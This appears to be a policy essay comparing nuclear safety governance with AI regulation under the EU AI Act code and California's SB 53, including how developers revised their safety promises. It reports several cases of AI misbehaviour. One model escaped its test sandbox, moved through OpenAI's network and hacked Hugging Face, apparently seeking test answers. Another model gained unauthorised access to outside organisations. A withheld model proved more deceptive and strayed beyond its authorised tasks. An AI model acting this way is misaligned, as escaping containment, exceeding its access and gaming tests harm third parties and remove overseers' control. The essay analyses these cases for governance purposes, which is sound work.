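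AI developers are more like the oil companies than the utilities, because they compete for the same customers and keep many of their methods secret. They may still fear, as the utilities did, that one company's disaster would bring a crackdown on all of them.

New companies are now testing whether that fear is enough in nuclear power itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, and some of the start-ups were years from generating electricity. But start-ups benefit from the industry's good record even if they don't help maintain it.

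### Fewer shutdowns and more electricity

The existing plants improved greatly after 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American reactors generated 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and 91 percent in 2010. The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level.

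Reliable equipment and well-trained operators contribute to both a plant's output and its safety, though higher output doesn't by itself make a plant safer. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to take much of INPO's advice. This is another example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's favourable case. The same method might achieve less for safety work that doesn't pay for itself.

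It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and researchers can't compare members with non-members. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the additional regulation and stronger enforcement that followed the accident. In the 1990s, owners also closed several troubled plants, which raised average performance, and states began opening electricity generation to competition, which made each extra day of operation more valuable. Output rose fastest in that decade, more than ten years after INPO began. The delay is consistent with these other explanations, but also with INPO not having much authority until Peach Bottom.

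Accident counts can't show how far safety has improved either. The United States has had no core meltdown since 1979, in roughly 4,700 reactor-years (about 100 reactors running for 47 years). If the true risk had been one meltdown in every 1,600 reactor-years, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no meltdowns in that time. A much lower risk would also fit this record.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

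In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977, happened to find a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. It covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which nobody had designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

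Cooling water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, and the boric acid in the water had eaten away the steel. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 but judged it unlikely because they expected operators to notice a leak before the acid did much damage. NRC staff wanted plants at risk of such cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but they let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002.

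Peer review also failed to stop the corrosion, even though it went on for years and INPO's teams almost certainly visited the plant during that time. A second set of inspectors adds protection only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Here the regulator and the industry shared a wrong assumption, and most of INPO's inspectors came from the industry.

The failure led to changes at the plant and the regulator. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* lists 51 recommendations that an internal inquiry made to the agency. Senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had fixed the organisational problems behind the incident.

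The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that both INPO and the NRC inspected some plants with too little rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO doesn't publish the grades it gives plants.

A strong voluntary system can also give a regulator a reason to do less. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own, and he has defended plans to reduce NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cuts back because INPO is thorough, part of the extra safety INPO provides will only replace safety the NRC used to provide, much as the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model relied on the specialist. Peach Bottom suggests that such cuts would also leave INPO with less power over a stubborn utility.

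### A duty with no fixed stopping point

British law deals with the gaps in a list of rules by adding a general duty for employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) explains that courts have taken this to mean a company must reduce any foreseeable and significant risk unless the cost, time or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

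Suppose that a safety measure would prevent £1 million of expected harm, and that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than five times the benefit. A company needn't pay £6 million for the measure, but if a new design later cuts the price to £3 million, the measure becomes compulsory without any change in the law. The duty covers every significant risk, so a company can't lawfully neglect one just because it isn't on a list.

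Companies set out their hazards and precautions in a document called a safety case. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation judge whether the precautions are good enough, partly by comparing them with "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods. If leading companies improve, inspectors may expect more from all companies. That could spread good ideas but also give a leader a reason to hold back on improvements, as in Lutz and colleagues' model.

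Offshore oil offers some evidence for this approach. Britain adopted safety cases there after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission notes that many people credit systems like the safety case with the better record elsewhere. Differences in the workforce or the type of work could also explain some of the gap. The duty still has to be enforced. In 2003, a gas line ruptured on a BP platform in the North Sea, and BP admitted it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode.

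An open-ended duty can also turn into box-ticking. The British government complains that nuclear safety cases have become too detailed and that consultants write them to satisfy regulators. It also objects to a guideline that aims to keep the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, less than 1 percent of the average annual dose from all sources. The government says this guideline leads regulators to demand upgrades with no health benefit. If so, an open-ended duty can also cause effort substitution, because companies are spending money on an easily measured dose that they could have spent on a more serious risk. But this government wants to build reactors faster, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of caution.

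Part of the problem is that "reasonably practicable" is vague. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group that the prime minister commissioned, disputes over the phrase encourage risk aversion and add cost and delay. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. A definition would make the duty more predictable, but companies could treat a precise one as a new threshold to aim for. Wangmo reported in September that some of the related work on defining risk was more than 90 days late (*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

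The United States may abandon its own open-ended duty to reduce radiation doses. For 50 years, nuclear companies have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when already below the legal limits. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC has proposed removing this requirement. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the requirement was fair in principle but in practice had forced companies into ever stricter measures and left people unsure what counted as reasonable.

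Deciding what is reasonable takes expertise. An inspector who doesn't understand a plant may accept a bad argument for doing nothing, or demand every possible upgrade as a precaution. British regulators lost expertise in the 22 years between when the Sizewell B reactor started up and when construction began at Hinkley Point C, and the government admits that the regulators' pay for specialists has fallen behind. INPO avoided this problem by matching industry salaries and borrowing engineers from its members. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million for each American reactor. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI also has an open-ended part, and regulators will have to compete with frontier developers for the people they need to enforce it.

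## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets a legal minimum for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 55*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these companies to test their models, partly by attacking them on purpose, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely as other firms build on a model.

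These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out its safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show the regulator that it meets the Act's duties by "alternative adequate means".

### Which models the Act covers

The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Article 51 on activeMind.legal. A developer can contest this by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend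 the duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Models that anyone can download aren't exempt, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A developer can count training operations before anyone has tested the model, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But it can miss progress made after the initial training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

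6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, which is below the threshold. Suppose the developer then adds a fifth more training to teach the model to reason at length. The total rises to only 7.6 × 10²⁴. If the model now writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, each answer takes a hundred times as much computing. The model may be able to solve much harder problems, but the computing it uses to answer them doesn't count as training.

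In its questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding (the software and tools around a model). It can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but somebody has to notice the danger first, whereas the threshold applies automatically. A developer just below the threshold also has a reason to improve its model with tools and longer reasoning instead of more training.

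The code deals better with later progress in models the Act already covers. A developer must update its safety report if further training, new tools or more computing per answer materially changes what a model can do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. With some exceptions, it must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

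### Four compulsory risks and a search for others

Every full assessment under the code must cover four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

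The developer must then look for other systemic risks by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and working out which are systemic. The code gives examples, including major accidents, public mental health and the concentration of power. Testing must also include open-ended work to find unexpected behaviour.

This search is the code's best protection against the neglect of uncovered work, since a developer can't ignore a systemic risk just because it isn't one of the four. But the developer decides which risks count as systemic. For example, Amodei's proposed law would have left out chatbots that manipulate lonely users. The code includes public mental health among its examples, so a signatory has to consider the problem. The developer could still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, because older and weaker chatbots can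 also manipulate lonely people, which means the harm isn't specific to the most advanced models.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of danger, based on what a model can do, and include at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It must add a safety margin, explain why the risk is acceptable, and stop developing or selling the model if it isn't. Because developers set their own levels, two companies with equally dangerous models could set different ones, and only one might have to hold its model back. The regulator sees both companies' reasons and can challenge them.

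### What the developer still decides

| Subject | What the code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A full risk assessment before release | How fast to train and release models |
| Safety staff and computing power | "Appropriate" resources | How many people and how much computing |
| Length of testing | Enough time to do it competently, with 20 business days as an example | The actual number of days |
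| Outside testers | Independent ones, with exceptions | Which qualified testers to use |
| Security | Protection against non-state attackers and insiders | Which other attackers to expect |
| Long-term safety research | No set amount | How much to do, if any |

The code touches on the pace of development by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of danger, which gives the regulator some warning. But a developer may go as fast as it likes if its risks stay acceptable by its own criteria. The regulator may let a developer it trusts release a model up to 15 business days before handing over the full safety report, provided the developer submits a shorter one straight away.

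Developers could come to treat 20 business days as the most testing they need to do. The figure is only an example of a period that suits most risks and testing methods, but it is the only number a lawyer can cite. A developer that used to test for eight weeks might decide that four are enough, although one that used to test for one week would have a reason to take longer.

Some of the code's most specific requirements concern security. Among other things, developers must encrypt stored models and restrict access to them. At a minimum, they must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They have to plan for a hostile government, which could spend far more, only if they expect such an attack. None of these security requirements apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

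Some work under the code is therefore much easier to check than the rest. An inspector can see whether a company encrypts its files or has put an executive in charge of monitoring risk, but can't easily tell whether it has enough good testers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay predicts that effort will shift towards whatever the inspector can see. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) could add to this shift. It covers both how companies divide responsibility for risk and what staff, money and computing power they provide, but it concentrates on the first and offers a detailed checklist only for that. A company could complete the checklist without hiring any extra testers, although it would still have to give the people responsible "appropriate" resources.

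The code is harder to treat as a fixed minimum than a staffing ratio is, because it requires developers to use testing methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If one company invents a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, the others may have to adopt it without any change in the law. Like the open-ended duty in British nuclear law, this requirement can give a leading company a reason not to disclose an improvement. It also does little about a problem that every developer neglects, because there is no advanced practice to match.

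Long-term research is the clearest example of work the code leaves uncovered. In the preamble, signatories recognise that the code should encourage them to advance the science of AI safety, but none of its ten commitments requires a research programme on, say, how to control systems much more capable than today's. The commitments do require reports, updates, records and random samples from each relevant test, and the people best qualified to produce these may be those who would otherwise do the research.

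### Who signed, and the first enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies and other organisations had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list.

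The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. But if the regulator accepts a lower standard from companies that didn't sign, the signatories will again be at a competitive disadvantage for doing safety work that their rivals can skip.

The regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine developers for refusing to answer a request for information. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), fewer than INPO would need to inspect two nuclear sites at once.

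The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on the models. Both channels could help the office learn about neglected safety work that no company would put in its own report.

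Two incidents in the summer soon tested the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both developers had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, the office used its first requests to leading developers to ask, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

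Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development, and the code covers a model's whole life, including before release. The lawyers' argument is also weaker if the model being tested is already on the market.

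If the lawyers are right, much of what a developer does with an unreleased model falls outside the code. A company could comply fully with the rules for its public models while using a more capable model internally with weaker safeguards. The first dispute under the Act could settle whether the code's minimum applies before release, so it may matter more for uncovered safety work than any fine.

None of these accounts reports whether developers have cut or expanded the safety work that the code leaves out. It is early to expect such evidence, since the enforcement powers are only four months old. The safety reports must describe the resources that a developer gives its testing teams, but not how many people work on research that no rule requires. The AI Office may therefore see the covered work grow without being able to tell where the staff came from. Comparing developers just above and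 just below the compute threshold, using staff records from before the code took effect, would be better than comparing signatories with Meta, because the Act binds Meta too.

### When another firm finishes the work

Many firms adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use, and the Act has separate rules for those that build "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). How these rules combine with those for general-purpose models could affect safety, as Laufer and colleagues show in their model of a developer and a specialist.

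In that model, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one firm or both, and the firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the developer builds its AI model to some level of safety. The specialist sees that level and can add to it but can't reduce it. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and if either firm walks away, both get nothing. Because the developer moves before the specialist, it can leave safety work to the specialist.

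In the earlier example, final safety was 2 without a rule, and the developer earned 3. If the developer does no safety work, it has no costs and earns 2, its half of the revenue, for each unit of safety the rule requires the specialist to deliver. It therefore earns more by doing no safety work if the minimum is above 1.5. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing. A minimum between 1.5 and 2, slightly weaker than what the firms were already doing, lowers final safety to that minimum, and one above 2 raises it.

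Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range always exists just below the unregulated level if both firms get a share of the revenue and costs rise with the square of the safety added. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger. In this example, it runs from 1.75 to 2 if the developer gets a quarter of the revenue, and from about 1.26 to 2 if the developer gets three-quarters.

The table applies their formulas to several rules, with revenue shared equally.

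| Minimum | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist only: 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist only: 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer only: 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer 2, finished product 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strong minimum safety rule that applies only to the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing.

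Minimums on both firms work better because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it. Without a rule, each does less than would be best for the two together. In the last row, final safety doubles and both firms earn more. Laufer and colleagues prove that small increases in both minimums, starting from what the firms already do, always make both firms better off. But if the regulator kept raising the two minimums in step, both firms would earn less than they did without a rule once the minimums exceeded 3 for the developer and 6 for the finished product.

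For frontier models, the EU's current rules most resemble the developer-only row, in which safety rises at the developer's expense. Models below the compute threshold are more worrying. Their developers must document them and follow copyright rules, but don't have the safety duties in Article 55. From December 2027, a specialist that builds a high-risk system on such a model will have to make the system meet a minimum safety standard. If that standard is weak, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the specialist, as in the second row.

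The rule can backfire only if the developer was already doing some safety work, which in the model it does because safer products earn more. That motive is plausible for making a medical chatbot reliable, but less plausible for adding safeguards against helping a terrorist, which protect people who aren't customers. A developer that had no commercial reason to add those safeguards has none to cut when the rule takes effect.

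Several other assumptions limit how well the model applies to the EU. It has only one developer, so it leaves out races between developers. It also leaves out the possibility that a specialist makes an AI model less safe, for example by retraining it in a way that removes its refusals. Finally, Laufer and colleagues measure safety on a single scale, so the model can't represent a developer that improves its security while cutting its safety research. One version adds performance as a second scale and can represent a firm giving up safety for performance, but it still counts security and research as the same kind of safety.

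## California's disclosure law and what AI companies promise beyond it

California leaves more to the developer than the EU does. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety rules, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them. The law sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

The legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to an outside audit every year and be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".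 SB 53, the softer second attempt, took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What the law requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

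- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of lonely users one at a time would fall outside this definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

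Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it deals with ten subjects, including the danger levels it tests for, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased models. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework calls for.

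Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For any company subject to these penalties, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

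New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and requires them to register with the state, but does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both states' requirements as stronger than California's.

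### Why a company might promise less

An earlier draft of the law did "not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans, as a California Assembly committee noted, and the final law doesn't either. A court therefore can't penalise a company for making a weak promise, though it can penalise a company that breaks a strict one.

A company that tests each new model for six weeks on average, with a standard deviation of one week, would break a promise of at least six weeks on about half its releases and a promise of at least four weeks on about one in 44. To keep the six-week promise as reliably as the four-week one, it would have to plan for eight weeks of testing and release every model two weeks later. It could also promise "sufficient" testing, which hardly any release would clearly violate. SB 53 allows all three promises.

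A paper mill with erratic discharges faces a similar problem. Because the state sets its limit, the mill can get a safety margin only by polluting less, whereas an AI developer can get one by promising less.

The penalty alone is a weak reason to do so, since $1 million is little compared with the value of an early release. Bad publicity and other lawsuits probably matter more. But publicity can also discourage a company from weakening its framework, because it has to make the change in public and explain why. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic similarly argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

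Outsiders can also compare companies, because all the frameworks must cover the same ten subjects. A company that says little about outside testers will stand out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, already rates nine leading developers. But comparison is harder when each company defines its own danger levels, since two companies can use the same words for different amounts of risk.

State guidance could help with that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. If the state recommended measurable danger levels and minimum testing times, vague promises would look worse. But it could do little more than recommend, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to reject a framework as too weak.

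Singer and colleagues also defend the law's flexibility. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could lock in bad policy, whereas disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. This is a good reason to start with disclosure. But the evidence will be poor if companies respond by disclosing less about what they intend to do.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

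Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

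The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's wording meant. A company with a loosely worded framework would find it easier to convince a court that it had complied.

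In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four dangers and give it a risk tier from one to three for each, so the company does not seem to have responded to the Midas complaint by promising as little as possible. The four dangers are the EU code's compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The EU's more detailed rule may have led OpenAI to promise more in California than SB 53 requires.

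OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept this promise. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company released three more models or previews by early September without publishing a tier for any of them. It had assessed them under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI promised a lot but didn't do it, so the problem is enforcement more than low ambition.

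California sued OpenAI in November over its models' attack on Hugging Face that July. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

The two older laws affect promises differently. A claim that a company misled people depends on what it told them, so the law against misleading people gives companies another reason to say less. A nuisance claim depends on the danger itself, so a company can't avoid one by keeping quiet. Like the open-ended duty in British nuclear law, nuisance law covers dangers that nobody has listed.

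### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic also separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers compliance with SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
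|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting legal requirements | Voluntary safety policy |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
| Regular publications | None beyond those the law requires | Risk reports every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
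| If Anthropic breaks it | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No penalty under SB 53 for breaking a purely voluntary promise |

SB 53 applies to the voluntary policy in one respect. It prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in Anthropic's voluntary risk reports.

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its voluntary policy, was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

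Anthropic had promised more than the law required and dropped part of the extra soon after the law arrived, which fits the idea that compliance acts as a ceiling. Its stated reasons, however, are competition and the absence of stronger laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

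In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three more specific reasons. Its danger levels had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

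Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. That option shows that even without any legal penalty, a company that wants to be seen keeping its word has a reason to promise less when its promises become hard to keep.

These are the company's own explanations for its retreat, and blaming rivals and governments is convenient for it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. People noticed, as one would expect from the argument from reputation, but their criticism didn't make the company restore the promise.

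Anthropic's next steps are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the legal minimum acts as a ceiling. The company still does more than publish a framework and follow it, which is all the law requires. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it can maintain alone. It also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and set itself goals that no law requires, such as research into unusually strong security. But these goals are weaker than the old promise, since Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments". The company can also change the policy whenever it likes, and had issued three more versions by the end of May.

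SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change even if the promise to pause had been in the legal document. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it published both on the first day.

The law probably didn't lead companies like Anthropic to move much effort away from safety work it doesn't cover, because they were already doing most of what it requires. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily. Some staff may have moved from research to compliance documents, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

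### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat before SB 53 became law. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

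SB 53 can't explain this clause, because Newsom signed the law five months later. The wording suggests that competition was the reason. The clause resembles behaviour in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where an unsafe move by one player made an unsafe reply more likely.

Anthropic's new policy also ties some of its commitments to what rivals do. The company commits to following its stricter recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, may do less if a rival does less. A rule that set minimum safeguards for all developers could therefore improve either company's safeguards. SB 53 sets a minimum only for disclosure, so a rival can still release a model with weak safeguards as long as it hasn't promised better ones.

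KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The retreat involved four competing companies and began at OpenAI before SB 53, so competition looks like a much more likely cause than the law.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

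OpenAI's holding back the model despite competitive pressure to release it is the best evidence from the first year of California's law, SB 53, that a company will do more than the law requires. SB 53 doesn't set an alignment standard, so OpenAI could probably have released the model lawfully if it had disclosed the test results and followed its own framework.

The law may still have played some part. If OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing such a model, SB 53 made that standard legally binding. The attorney general was also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and served the company a subpoena the day after the Reuters report, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation gave OpenAI good reason to avoid a second incident.

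OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want to give a deceptive agent access to their computers. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a strong product to sell, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The wait hurt its business much less than an open-ended pause would have.

The attack itself is probably the most important explanation. In August, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Nuclear utilities also became much more willing to do more than their rules required after Three Mile Island. OpenAI may become less cautious as memory of the attack fades, or if a rival pulls ahead.

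### Models that never leave the company

The Hugging Face attack came from a part of OpenAI's work that SB 53 hardly covers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

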